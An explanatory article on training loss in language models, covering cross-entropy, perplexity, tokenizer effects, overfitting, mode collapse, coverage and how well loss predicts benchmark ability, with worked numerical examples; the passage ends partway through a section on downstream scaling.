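# Training loss as a measure of language model quality: overfitting, overtraining and mode collapse

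## What training loss measures

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn to predict the next small piece of text from everything before it. Training loss is a model's average error when it makes these predictions on its training text, and developers train the model by reducing it. A lower loss usually goes with a more capable model, but sometimes the loss keeps falling while the model starts to give worse answers, or nearly the same answer every time. Some models also improve at their tasks while their error on text they weren't trained on rises.

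### Tokens, probabilities and cross-entropy

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which can be whole words, fragments of words, punctuation marks or single characters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, often of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every entry in that vocabulary. The training program compares those probabilities with the token that came next, then adjusts the model's weights to make that token slightly more probable in that context.

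The error on one token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". Feed the model "I really like", look up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and take the negative natural log. Do the same for every other token in the text and average the results. That average is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of N tokens t₁ … t_N,

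loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁),

where p is the model's probability for token i given all the earlier ones. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

Suppose a model gave three successive tokens the probabilities 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their losses are 0.693, 1.386 and 2.079, and the mean is 1.386. The exponential of the mean is the perplexity, which here is exactly 4. This means the model's average uncertainty was the same as in a choice among four equally likely tokens. Loss and perplexity carry the same information, and some developers report the loss as "log-perplexity".

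A model that predicts a text better can compress it into a smaller file. An ideal code can store a token of probability p in −log₂ p bits, so the three tokens above take 1, 2 and 3 bits. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist (Pachocki, 2026), also treats prediction and compression as equivalent.

Two effects of the logarithm explain many of the problems with loss. First, the penalty for a confident mistake has no upper limit. A token that the model gave a probability of 0.001 has a loss of 6.9 nats, and one given a probability of one in a million has a loss of 13.8. Second, the loss depends on the probability of the right token, whether or not that token was the model's top choice. For example, two models might answer ten questions with two possible answers each. Model A always puts 0.7 on its preferred answer and gets seven right. Model B always puts 0.99 on its preferred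 answer and gets eight right. A's average loss is 0.61 and B's is 0.93, so choosing by loss would select A, even though it has fewer correct answers. If B had got nine right, its loss would have been 0.47, lower than A's. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) derives the general condition: when a model becomes more confident, perplexity favours it only if its accuracy has risen enough to match.

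### The part of the loss that no model can remove

A perfect model would still have a loss above zero, because text is not fully predictable. Plenty of words can follow "I really like". Write P for the true distribution of the next token and Q for the model's distribution. The expected loss then splits exactly into two parts:

cross-entropy(P, Q) = H(P) + KL(P ‖ Q).

H(P) is the entropy, the average of −ln P(token) under the true distribution. A model that predicted the true probabilities exactly would have this loss. The other term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, is the average of ln(P(token)/Q(token)), also under the true distribution. It is never negative, and it is zero only when P and Q are identical.

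If two words are equally likely to come next, the entropy is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. A model that puts 0.9 on one word and 0.1 on the other has an expected loss of 1.204. The extra 0.511 is the KL divergence, which more training could remove, but no model can have an expected loss below 0.693.

*Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) describes the entropy as strictly a property of the data, while the KL term goes to zero as training succeeds. Entropy is present even when a task has a definite right answer. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) gives the example of computer code. Many programs meet the same specification with different variable names, formatting or algorithms, so the exact tokens are uncertain even though the required behaviour is not.

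*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (2023) notes that nobody can tell from the loss alone how much of it is entropy and how much is the model's own error. Separating the two requires an estimate of how unpredictable the text is, which takes human judgement. Two models can still be compared on the same text with the same tokenizer, because the entropy cancels and the difference in loss is the difference in KL divergence. Comparing losses on different texts is a serious problem, since a model can have a much lower loss on repetitive code than on poetry just because the code is easier to predict.

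### Why the tokenizer changes the number

Cross-entropy is an average per token, and different tokenizers split the same text into different numbers of tokens. Two models can therefore predict a text equally well but have different losses. For example, two models might give a text the same total probability, for a total loss of 60 nats. If one model's tokenizer splits the text into 20 tokens, its loss is 3.0 nats per token and its perplexity is about 20. If the other's splits it into 30, its loss is 2.0 and its perplexity is about 7.4.

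The usual remedy is to divide by bytes, which belong to the text and not to the tokenizer. *Byte Language Models* (2026) gives the conversion:

bits per byte = (tokens ÷ bytes) × (loss per token ÷ ln 2).

Both models in the example come out at 0.87. *Bridging the Gap for Tokenizer-Free Language Models* (2019) justified the conversion on the grounds that a test text contains the same amount of information however it is segmented. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (2024) describes evaluation software that reports bits per byte alongside perplexity per word and per byte.

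The problem came up again in November 2026, when Pachocki proposed perplexity as a shared measure for AI companies. On the same day, Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, objected that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. A naive comparison would therefore place them closer to any fixed limit than they really are. Several people at OpenAI replied that adjusting for this is not hard.

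Bits per byte is a good adjustment but not a perfectly neutral one. Schaeffer and Koyejo (2026), in *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them*, tested it on untrained models that spread their probability evenly over the vocabulary. Such a model has a per-token loss equal to the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 10.8 nats for a vocabulary of 50,000, so the smallest vocabulary looks best. The untrained models still score differently in bits per byte, and on English web text vocabularies of around 24,000 entries score best. This is because a typical tokenizer gives common strings their own tokens, so spreading probability evenly over its vocabulary favours ordinary English more than spreading it evenly over bytes does. Schaeffer and Koyejo prove that no metric can give its best score only to the true distribution, give equal predictions equal scores, and also give all untrained models the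 same score. Bits per byte meets only the first two conditions. It fairly measures which combination of model and tokenizer encodes a text in fewer bits, which is a narrower question than which model is better.

### The stages of training

Developers minimise cross-entropy directly in only some of the stages that produce an assistant. The first and longest stage is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict a very large body of text, such as web pages, books and code. This produces a base model, which continues documents, so it may well follow a question with more questions.

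Post-training covers everything after pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the model on a much smaller set of example answers, still using cross-entropy but usually counting only the answer's tokens, not the prompt's. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers instead of predicting a fixed text. A grader or an automatic check scores them, and the training program makes high-scoring answers more likely. According to Raschka, pretraining equips the model with knowledge, and post-training lets it access that knowledge.

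A loss figure for a well-known model normally describes the base model, which most users never use. Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), stresses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage, where models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as assistants. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that perplexity therefore leaves out at least half of what matters.

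### Training loss and validation loss

Training loss is the model's cross-entropy on the text it is learning from, and validation loss is its cross-entropy on held-out text, which developers never use to update the model.

When the model sees each text only once, training loss and validation loss are nearly equal. The training program computes the loss on each batch before using that batch to adjust the weights, so training loss, like validation loss, is measured on text the model has not yet learned from. Small differences remain, for instance because the validation set has a different mix of sources or because web text contains duplicates.

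When a model makes a second pass through the same data (each full pass is an epoch), its training loss starts to measure memory as well as prediction, because the weights already reflect those exact sentences. In *A Scaling Theory of Multi-Epoch Pretraining*, Yang, Miao and Bordelon (2026) trained models repeatedly on fixed samples of 10 to 100 million tokens from FineWeb, a collection of web text. Training loss kept falling throughout, but validation loss reached its lowest point after roughly 9 to 14 epochs and then rose. Larger models reached that point in fewer epochs.

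Validation loss can rise steeply when a model trains on the same data for many epochs. In *Benefit and Cost of Random-Token Replacement under Repeated Data* (2026), a model with 336 million parameters (adjustable weights) trained on only 7.4 million tokens of Korean web text. Its validation loss reached a minimum of 4.89 after about five epochs, then rose to 7.61 after 32, which means its perplexity rose from about 130 to about 2,000. This result comes from a single run. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a 100-epoch run in which validation loss reached its minimum at epoch 16, then rose for the rest of training and ended well above its level after one epoch.

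Repeating the training data a few times does little harm. In *Dual-objective Language Models* (2025), validation loss fell throughout the runs with four repetitions. With 128 repetitions, the runs that relied most heavily on ordinary next-token prediction clearly overfitted. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarises earlier work as finding that a few passes over a fixed body of text can lower the loss nearly as much as the same quantity of fresh text, but that returns diminish sharply after that.

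Repetition of training data is most common in fine-tuning. SFT datasets are small, and many developers go through them several times. The same paper cites Meta's Llama 3, which was fine-tuned for "multiple epochs", and another model fine-tuned for five. At that stage, a falling training loss is weak evidence about anything beyond the training examples.

### Why loss became the standard measure

Loss is easy to measure because ordinary text already contains the right answer for each token, and nobody has to write questions or grade replies. It also changes smoothly with the probabilities the model assigns. If the probability of the right token goes from 0.10 to 0.12, the loss on that token falls by 0.18 nats, while the model's top answer, and so its score on a test, may not change. Developers can therefore see progress in the loss long before the model's answers improve.

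Loss falls predictably as models grow. The best-known formula, the Chinchilla scaling law, expresses it as a constant plus two terms, one that shrinks as a power of the number of parameters and one that shrinks as a power of the number of training tokens. The constant is the lowest achievable loss, which Majumdar identifies with the entropy of the text. A developer can fit this curve to small runs and forecast the loss of a large one before paying for it. Kaplan calls loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

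*What Scales in Cross-Entropy Scaling Law?* (2025) cites evidence that at very large scales loss falls more slowly than the power law predicts. In experiments with 32 models, only one of three components of cross-entropy followed a power law robustly, and that component made up a smaller share of the total in larger models.

### Overfitting, overtraining and mode collapse

Overfitting means fitting the training examples in ways that do not carry over to new data, so that training loss falls while validation loss rises. Overtraining means pretraining a model on more tokens than the compute-optimal number for its size, which is the number that gives the lowest loss for the computing power spent. Some writers use the word for any training that goes on long enough to do harm. Mode collapse means that a model's answers to one prompt concentrate on a few possibilities and vary less than the population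 they should represent.

Mode collapse is different from model collapse, in which models degrade over several generations as each one trains on text that earlier models wrote. Mode collapse can appear in a single model trained only on human writing.

The evidence on whether a low loss makes a good model concerns three gaps, and a result about one often leaves the others unresolved. One gap is between training loss and held-out loss. It opens when a model memorises a small dataset, and developers can watch it directly by plotting the two curves together.

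Held-out loss is also an imperfect measure of ability. It averages cross-entropy over every token, including the many that have no bearing on whether an answer is right. It is computed on text that people wrote, whereas in use the model has to build on its own earlier tokens, including any mistakes. Loss and ability can diverge for a long time. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) studied models that fill in masked words instead of writing from left to right, and repeated their training data for up to 1,000 epochs. Validation loss eventually rose, but performance on tasks typically got worse only much later.

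A model's answers can also be good individually but lack variety as a set. A model asked to roll a die may reply "four", which is a good answer. If it replies "four" to all of the next 600 requests, each reply is still valid on its own, and the problem is visible only across the whole set.

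## What theory says a low loss does and does not guarantee

If a model's KL divergence from the true distribution of text were zero, its writing would be statistically identical to human writing, errors included. Real models always have some divergence left, and its total over a whole document matters more than its average per token. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits how differently two distributions can behave:

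|P(A) − Q(A)| ≤ √(KL(P ‖ Q) / 2),

where A is any property a document might have, such as containing a factual error. If a model's divergence is 0.02 nats per document, the share of its documents with an error is within 10 percentage points of the share in human text. That is a real guarantee, but divergence adds up over tokens. A model only 0.01 nats per token from the truth is 10 nats away over a 1,000-token document. The inequality then gives a limit above 1, which rules nothing out.

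### A good loss with bad text

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives a simple example of a model with a very low loss and terrible output. The paper is about image models, but the argument, which it credits to an earlier paper by van den Oord and Dambre, also applies to text.

Take an excellent language model p and a useless one q that produces random tokens. Build a third model that, before each document, uses p with probability 0.01 and q with probability 0.99. It writes gibberish 99 times out of 100. Yet the probability it gives to any document x is at least 0.01 × p(x), so

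loss on x ≤ −ln p(x) + ln 100.

The total penalty is at most 4.6 nats for a document of any length, which is less than 0.005 nats per token over 1,000 tokens. If p had a loss of 3.000, the mixture's loss would be at most 3.005, and its perplexity would be at most 20.2, compared with 20.1 for p. *How Faithful is your Synthetic Data?* (2021) repeats the argument as a reason to judge a model's samples one by one instead of scoring the whole distribution.

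The example is less alarming for a chatbot, because chatbots start from a prompt. Theis and colleagues make this point themselves about tasks such as filling in the missing part of an image. Once the mixture has some real text x to continue, the weight on the good model becomes

α = σ(ln p(x) − ln q(x) − ln 99),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Suppose q spreads its probability evenly over 50,000 tokens, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and p has a loss of 3 nats per token. Each token of the prompt then shifts the log-odds towards p by 7.8 nats. After one typical token α is about 0.96, and after two it is above 0.9999. A model that writes gibberish from a blank page would answer almost any prompt perfectly well.

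The whole penalty therefore falls on the first few tokens of each document. A developer who plotted loss by token position would see it, even though it is too small to notice in the average loss. The mixture also proves only that such a model can exist, and Theis and colleagues do not claim that ordinary training produces one.

### Good text with a bad loss

The opposite case is a model that has memorised its training set. Theis and colleagues describe a lookup table that stores the training images and returns one at random. Every sample looks real because it is a training image, but the table performs very badly on new images.

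A language model could be a table that stores a million different training documents of 1,000 tokens each and gives each one a probability of one in a million. Its training loss would be 13.8 nats per document, or 0.014 per token. No model could get close to that loss on new text, because of the entropy of language. The table gives any document it doesn't contain a probability of zero, so its loss on that document is infinite.

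Validation loss immediately reveals a pure lookup table, but it can fail to reveal a blend that uses the table 99% of the time and an ordinary good model the other 1%. The blend's training loss stays at about 0.014 nats per token. Its validation loss is at most 0.005 nats per token worse than the good model's, by the same ln 100 argument. 99% of its samples are flawless copies of human writing. A developer who looked only at validation loss and samples would find nothing wrong. Comparing the two losses would reveal the problem, since the loss is about 0.014 nats per token on the training text and about 3 on new text.

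### Why missing answers cost more than wrong ones

In both examples, the loss hardly changes when a model puts most of its probability on something unwanted, provided it keeps a little on everything that people do write. This is because cross-entropy averages −ln Q over the true distribution P, so it counts only tokens that occur in human text. A wrong answer that never occurs there raises the loss only by taking probability from the right ones, whereas a good answer that the model has nearly ruled out enters the average directly, with a very large −ln Q.

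Suppose a question has ten equally common good answers. The lowest possible expected loss is then ln 10, or 2.30 nats. Four models might do as follows:

| Model | Probability on each good answer | Share of its answers that are good | Expected loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches people exactly | 0.10 | 100% | 2.30 |
| Wrong half the time | 0.05 | 50% | 3.00 |
| Wrong 84% of the time | 0.016 | 16% | 4.14 |
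| Collapsed onto one answer | 0.91 on one, 0.01 on each of the other nine | 100% | 4.15 |

The collapsed model never gives a wrong answer, but its loss is slightly higher than that of a model that is wrong 84% of the time. If it gave any of the nine remaining answers zero probability, its loss would be infinite. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) notes that cross-entropy forces a model to put some probability on every sample in the training data, and questions whether this is desirable.

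Theis and colleagues show the same asymmetry in a small experiment. They fitted a single bell-shaped distribution to data in separate clusters. Minimising the KL divergence spread the distribution over all the clusters and the empty space between them, while minimising either of two other measures of distance made it cover only one cluster.

Mode collapse raises cross-entropy as long as the evaluation text contains the variety that the model has lost. For the same reason, training on a broad body of text discourages collapse. This protection is much weaker in supervised fine-tuning, where a dataset may hold only one example answer per prompt. *Entropy Regularization* (Dhanakshirur, Ousherovitch and Tewari, 2026) studies this case for mathematics and code, where many different solutions can pass an automatic check. If two models both give the expert's solution a probability of 0.4, one might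 spread the remaining 0.6 over other correct solutions and the other over mistakes. Both have a loss of 0.92 nats on the example, but the first always passes the check and the second passes 40% of the time. The paper also constructs a case in which minimising cross-entropy selects the worse of the available models. Its remedy adds a term based on the entropy of the model's token predictions, which improved accuracy on the paper's mathematics and coding benchmarks.

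### Writing from its own text

During training, a language model predicts each token from the correct preceding tokens, even if it predicted those tokens badly. This procedure is called teacher forcing, and validation loss is computed the same way. When the model generates text, it continues from its own tokens, so it may face text unlike anything in its training data. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* warns that small errors can compound until the text degenerates.

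A common calculation makes the problem look hopeless. If each token has a chance ε of being a mistake, and one mistake spoils the answer, then an answer of T tokens is sound with probability

(1 − ε)^T.

A model that follows an excellent predictor 99% of the time and picks a random token the other 1% has a loss at most 0.01 nats per token higher than the predictor's. The chance that it writes 1,000 tokens without a random one is about 0.004%. If it picks a random token only 0.1% of the time, the extra loss is at most 0.001 nats per token, and the chance rises to 37%. Unlike with the mixture of whole documents, a better prompt doesn't prevent these errors.

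The formula assumes that the chance of a mistake is the same at every token, whatever came before, and that no mistake can be repaired. But an odd word is often harmless, and a model can correct its own errors. Errors also depend on earlier errors, which changes the calculation, and it is easy to get the direction of that change wrong.

In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) measured how errors depend on one another in long factual answers from three families of open models. Chakrabarti split each answer into separate claims, checked whether evidence supported them, and estimated how the rate of unsupported claims changed over the course of an answer. In the Qwen3 family, an unsupported claim was more likely after another unsupported claim than after a supported one. The ratio rose from 1.08 in the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, to 1.71 in the 8-billion-parameter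 model. Chakrabarti concludes that bigger models "snowball mistakes faster" and calls them less reliable.

In the same data, bigger models made far fewer mistakes overall. The chance of an unsupported claim after a supported one fell from 0.74 in the smallest model to 0.29 in the 8-billion-parameter model. The chance after an unsupported claim, calculated by multiplying these rates by the ratios, also fell, from about 0.80 to about 0.50. Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic, because a probability cannot exceed 1, so a starting rate of 0.74 limits the ratio to about 1.35.

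The change over the course of an answer needs the same care. These are Chakrabarti's estimates for two Qwen3 models on the LongFact++ benchmark, with the last column worked out from the other two:

| Parameters | Unsupported at the start | Relative rise by the end | Unsupported at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 63.0% | 13.9% | about 72% |
| 32 billion | 11.1% | 152.8% | about 28% |

The larger model deteriorates more, by 17 percentage points against 9, but still performs far better at the end. The model with 4 billion parameters, in the middle of the family, deteriorated most, by about 23 points. The study's most striking figure, a 39-fold growth in degradation, comes from a different benchmark, FActScore, where the relative rise was 5.8% in a small model and 229.6% in the largest. The small model had little room to get worse because 90% of its claims were unsupported at the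 start.

Clustered errors also make an error-free answer more likely than the independence formula implies. If each claim depends only on the one before it, Chakrabarti's rates for the 8-billion-parameter model give a long-run rate of about 37% unsupported claims. If errors were independent at that rate, about 1% of ten-claim answers would have no errors. With clustering, about 3% have none, because the same number of errors falls in fewer answers, so the answers with errors have more of them on average.

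Chakrabarti also ran an experiment to test whether the snowballing comes from the writing process itself or from later claims being harder. A stronger model scored every possible next token while the tested model wrote. Where the two models' scores differed by more than a threshold, the program reduced the probability of tokens with unusually large or small differences, while holding the average difference fixed. Unsupported claims in the rest of the answer fell by 35% to 74% across six models. This is better evidence than the correlations, but the method uses the stronger model's scores at each step, so some of the gain may come from that model's knowledge.

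### Whether generated text is as predictable as human text

Drift can also be measured without checking facts. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares a model's loss on human text with the entropy of the text it generates, which is the average of −ln Q over the tokens it samples. For a perfect model, both would equal the entropy of human text. A model is called entropy-calibrated when the two match.

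Earlier work had found that they do not match. The entropy per token rises as a model continues from its own text, so its predictions become increasingly uncertain. Cao and colleagues attribute this to accumulating errors. The usual fix is truncation, which removes the least likely tokens before each draw. Truncation keeps the text coherent but reduces variety, and it raises the loss because human writers sometimes use the removed tokens.

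The mismatch appears to shrink only slowly as models and datasets grow. Cao and colleagues first studied a simplified mathematical setting, in which the rate depends on how quickly frequencies drop from common items to rare ones. If the frequencies follow a power law with an exponent close to 1, rare items make up much of the data, and the mismatch shrinks very slowly as the dataset grows. They then measured models from 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters and found scaling exponents for text close to 0, much as the theory predicted. If the mismatch fell as model size to the power −0.05, for example, a 140-fold increase in size would remove only about a fifth of it.

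Larger models therefore accumulate error at about the same rate as smaller ones, even though their loss is lower and their text is better. Cao and colleagues suggest that this is why developers still sample from large models with about as much truncation as from small ones. They also prove that entropy can be reduced without raising loss, assuming a procedure that can fit models to predict the future entropy of a text. The proof shows that the trade-off is avoidable in principle, given that assumption, but does not supply a practical method.

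*Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (Farnia, 2026) reports what looks like the opposite result. In the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo families, whose training data are public, generated text had lower conditional entropy than the training data across model sizes, text lengths and sampling methods. The two findings concern different quantities. Cao and colleagues compare the uncertainty in a model's token probabilities with its loss on human text, while Farnia measures how much finished outputs vary beyond what their inputs explain, partly with a matrix-based version of entropy. A model's word choices could become more erratic while its documents, taken together, vary less than human ones. In both cases, a low validation loss has not been enough to make a model's output vary where, and as much as, its data does.

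### Coverage and repeated sampling

Many systems now use best-of-N sampling, in which a model writes N answers to a prompt and a checker, such as a set of tests for a program, picks the best. With a perfect checker, the success rate is pass@N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct. The model can therefore succeed even if it favours a wrong answer, as long as it gives the right one enough probability to turn up within N tries.

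Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Coverage Principle*, turn this into a definition. For a model π̂ and a data distribution π, the coverage profile is

Cov_N(π ‖ π̂) = the probability that π(y | x) / π̂(y | x) ≥ N,

where x is a random prompt and y is a full answer drawn from the data distribution. Despite its name, the number measures a failure of coverage, so lower is better. Suppose an answer has probability 0.2 in the data and 0.01 under the model. The ratio is 20, so the answer counts as uncovered at N = 16 and covered at N = 32.

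KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this same ratio. The coverage profile instead gives the share of cases in which the ratio is extreme. Two models can agree on the average and differ completely in the extremes, as in this example, which assumes that every answer in the data is correct:

- Model A gives correct answers 13.5% of its probability on every prompt, in the right proportions, and wastes the rest. Its KL divergence is −ln 0.135, or 2 nats.
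- Model B is perfect on nine prompts in ten. On the tenth it gives correct answers only about two billionths of its probability, for a divergence of 20 nats. Its average is also 2 nats.

With one attempt, A succeeds 13.5% of the time and B 90%. With 16 attempts, both succeed about 90% of the time. With 64 attempts, A succeeds 99.99% of the time and B still succeeds 90% of the time. A and B have the same cross-entropy, so a developer cannot use it to choose between them. The better choice depends on how many samples the developer plans to take.

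A low KL divergence does give some guarantee about coverage. Chen and colleagues prove that, for N of at least e (about 2.72),

Cov_N ≤ KL / ln(N/e).

For a divergence of 2 nats, guaranteeing that at most 10% of answers are uncovered requires an N of about 1.3 billion. The divergence is summed over the whole answer, so it tends to grow with length. Chen and colleagues prove that it can grow in proportion to the number of tokens even for a simple family of models. The number of samples in the guarantee then grows exponentially with the length of the answer, which makes the guarantee useless for long answers.

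The experiments used a synthetic graph-reasoning task whose true distribution is known, so both KL divergence and coverage can be computed. In one run of about 50,000 training steps, KL divergence improved throughout, while coverage improved at first and could then get worse. The checkpoint with the lowest divergence was therefore not the best for repeated sampling. The two measures predicted pass@N about equally well for small N, but coverage predicted it better for larger N. In another experiment, with problems of length 8, 16 and 24, final divergence grew in line with length, while final coverage did not depend on it.

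The paper's main theorem explains why next-token prediction with a cross-entropy loss can produce good coverage even when the cross-entropy itself is poor. If a candidate model gives 1% of documents less than a thousandth of their true probability, a training set of 10,000 documents will contain about 100 of them. The candidate's total loss on those 100 documents will be at least 690 nats higher than the true distribution's. The chance that it makes up this difference on the other documents is negligible, so training will not select it. This reasoning is much the same whether the candidate's probabilities are too low by a factor of a thousand or a trillion, although the KL divergence would be very different.

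Chen and colleagues illustrate this with a model of a single rare event. If the event happens once in 2,000 cases and the training set has 1,000 cases, there is a 61% chance that the event never appears in the training set. If it is missing, the best-fitting model gives it a probability of zero, and the KL divergence is infinite even though the model covers all but one case in 2,000.

The theorem assumes that the model can represent the true distribution and that training finds the exact best fit. Chen and colleagues analyse step-by-step training, which developers use in practice, only for a simplified linear model. In that model, ordinary gradient descent improves coverage but does worse on longer sequences, and normalising the gradients removes the dependence on sequence length. Good coverage also leads to useful answers only if the training data contains good answers reasonably often.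 If 10% of the answers in the data are correct, a failure of coverage can cause a failure ten times as large on the task.

Chen and colleagues propose choosing among a few checkpoints with a tournament instead of picking the one with the lowest validation loss. Nobody can compute a checkpoint's coverage profile directly, because the true probabilities of real text are unknown, but the checkpoints can be compared with each other. A simple version would take a set of held-out answers and, for each checkpoint, count how many answers each rival gives at least N times the probability that the checkpoint does. It would then select the checkpoint whose highest count against any rival is lowest. Each answer counts once, so a few enormous losses cannot decide the result as they can with an average. In the graph-reasoning experiment, the checkpoints selected by the tournament had better pass@N than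 those with the lowest divergence. The tournament's theoretical advantage over validation loss also grows with N, so it is much less useful for a chatbot that gives one answer and has no checker.

### Whether a test set can measure the loss

The examples so far use a model's true expected loss, which nobody observes. Developers estimate it by averaging the loss over a finite set of held-out documents. The logarithm makes this harder than estimating an error rate, because a single document can change the average loss by any amount, whereas one wrong answer changes an error rate by at most one divided by the number of questions.

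In *A Theoretical Framework for Statistical Evaluability of Generative Models*, Aiyer, Mansour and colleagues (2026) ask which measures of quality can be used to rank models reliably from a finite sample. They call a measure evaluable if a fixed number of test documents is enough to pick the better of two models with high probability, whatever the true distribution is. KL divergence is not evaluable, even if the ranking only has to be correct up to a constant factor. Two models may differ only on documents so rare that the test set contains none of them, and because the loss is unbounded, those documents can still determine which model has the lower KL divergence. The coverage profile is not evaluable either, although they give extra conditions under which it can be estimated.

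Measures with a fixed range are much easier to estimate from samples. For example, a test might score a program 1 if it runs correctly and 0 if it does not, and compare the model's average score with the average in human text. With a large enough finite sample, one can estimate that difference to any desired precision. The same is true of the largest difference over many such tests, provided the collection of tests is not too rich. For richer collections, one can still rank models up to a factor of 3.

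The negative result for KL divergence is consistent with the law of large numbers. For one finished model and independently chosen documents, the average held-out loss converges to the expected loss, but no fixed number of documents is enough for every model and every distribution. This convergence can fail if the model changes as the data grow. Suppose a developer retrains the model each time the test set grows, and the version tested on n documents has a loss of n³ nats on a kind of document with frequency 1/n². These documents add n nats to the expected loss, which therefore grows without limit. The chance that the test set contains even one of them is at most 1/n, so when n is large, the measured loss almost always excludes them.

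*Surprisal Theory is Tautological (without Rational Grounding)* (2026) gives three conditions under which the model that best fits the training data converges, as the data grow, to the one in its family with the lowest KL divergence. The family must be compact (roughly, closed and limited in extent), its models must always generate texts that end, and the expected text length must be finite. According to its appendix, the second condition is hard to verify for a whole family, even when the weights are bounded.

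The bad cases require losses that grow without limit, and the developer of a real model can prevent that by mixing its predictions with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. With a 50,000-token vocabulary and a weight of one in a million on the uniform distribution, this adds at most about a millionth of a nat to the loss on any token and caps that loss at about 24.6 nats. A kind of document that makes up one in a million documents can then add at most about 0.00002 nats per token to the average over documents.

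With that ceiling, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages, limits the sampling error for any distribution of losses. If the documents are independent and equally long, the average loss over 10,000 of them is within 0.33 nats per token of the true mean with 95% confidence. With a million documents, the margin is 0.033. The error is usually far smaller. For example, if losses vary between documents with a standard deviation of 0.5 nats per token, the standard error for 10,000 documents is 0.005. The possibility of unlimited losses is therefore a weak reason to distrust a validation loss measured on a large, representative sample. Conclusions drawn from that loss about rare documents deserve more distrust, because such documents barely affect the average once losses have a ceiling.

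Extreme losses cause problems in practice. *Improving Pretraining Data Using Perplexity Correlations* (2024) used the losses of many models to choose training data, and found that outliers made the standard estimators brittle. Its method replaces the values with their ranks, which have a fixed range. *CELEUS* (2026), a method for evaluating models with statistical guarantees, needs an upper limit on the loss, and its cross-entropy experiments used the largest loss observed in the pool of test examples. The resulting intervals missed the true value less than 5% of the time, as intended. However, that value was the average over the same pool, so the paper presents the result as an empirical comparison and claims no guarantee for text outside the pool.

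## Pretraining experiments: how well loss predicts ability

In theory, a model can have a low loss and still give poor answers. To find out how often this happens in ordinary training, researchers train many models, record their losses and test what they can do. Among models trained on the same data, those with a lower loss usually score better. The exceptions come from changes in the data, the architecture or the training method, and from repeating the same text many times.

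### Scores that follow the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, using the same mixture of English and Chinese text, tokenizer and architecture. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens and ran each on 12 tests, six in each language, covering trivia, common sense, reading, pronoun resolution, exam questions and mathematical word problems. The models answered from prompts, without fine-tuning.

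Scores followed the loss closely. The rank correlation, which is −1 if a lower loss always goes with a higher score, was −0.996 on the trivia benchmark TriviaQA and stronger than −0.94 on 10 of the 12 tests. The weakest was −0.80, on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Checkpoints from models of different sizes also had nearly the same scores when they had the same loss. This is a stronger result than the high correlations within a training run, which are not very surprising because most things about a model improve as it trains. The same relationship between loss and score appeared in 28 smaller models, which Du and colleagues trained separately on between 33 and 500 billion tokens. Meta's published figures for its LLaMA models fitted it too, except early in the largest model's training.

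This was not guaranteed, because a model can lower its average loss over a whole corpus without lowering its loss on the answers to these questions.

On four of the tests (MMLU, the word problems of GSM8K in English and in Chinese translation, and a Chinese exam benchmark), scores stayed at the level of guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, then rose. Researchers call an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it. Du and colleagues propose defining emergence by loss instead of size, so that a small model trained for long enough can also have an emergent ability.

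Other researchers had argued that such jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring, which hides gradual progress. Du and colleagues therefore rescored the two exam benchmarks using the probability of the correct option, and found the same threshold. They also used the Brier score, the squared error of the probabilities, where lower is better. It improved before the threshold, but only because the models were learning to guess evenly. Giving each of four options 25% yields a Brier score of 0.75, and the models did no better than that until their loss fell to about 2.2.

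The 2.2 figure is specific to this corpus and tokenizer, but the broader finding has held up in later work. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) compared several ways of stretching a limited dataset at several model sizes. Benchmark results from all the runs fell on one curve when plotted against validation loss in bits per byte. On GSM8K and other hard tests, the models were too weak for accuracy to be informative, so the paper used their loss on the reference answers instead. For those tests, the curve therefore shows that validation loss predicts another loss, rather than accuracy. *InfoLaw* (2026) reports a nearly linear relation between loss on benchmark text and benchmark scores, including for models trained on repeated data.

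### Tasks that do not follow a simple curve

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, asked the harder question of whether a developer can forecast a large model's scores from those of small models. Forecasting is easiest if the scores lie on a straight line when plotted against some simple function of the validation loss, such as its exponential. They re-examined 46 tasks from a 2024 study by Gadre and colleagues and found this pattern in only 18 of them (39%). On the rest, scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, were too noisy to fit, or stayed flat and then jumped.

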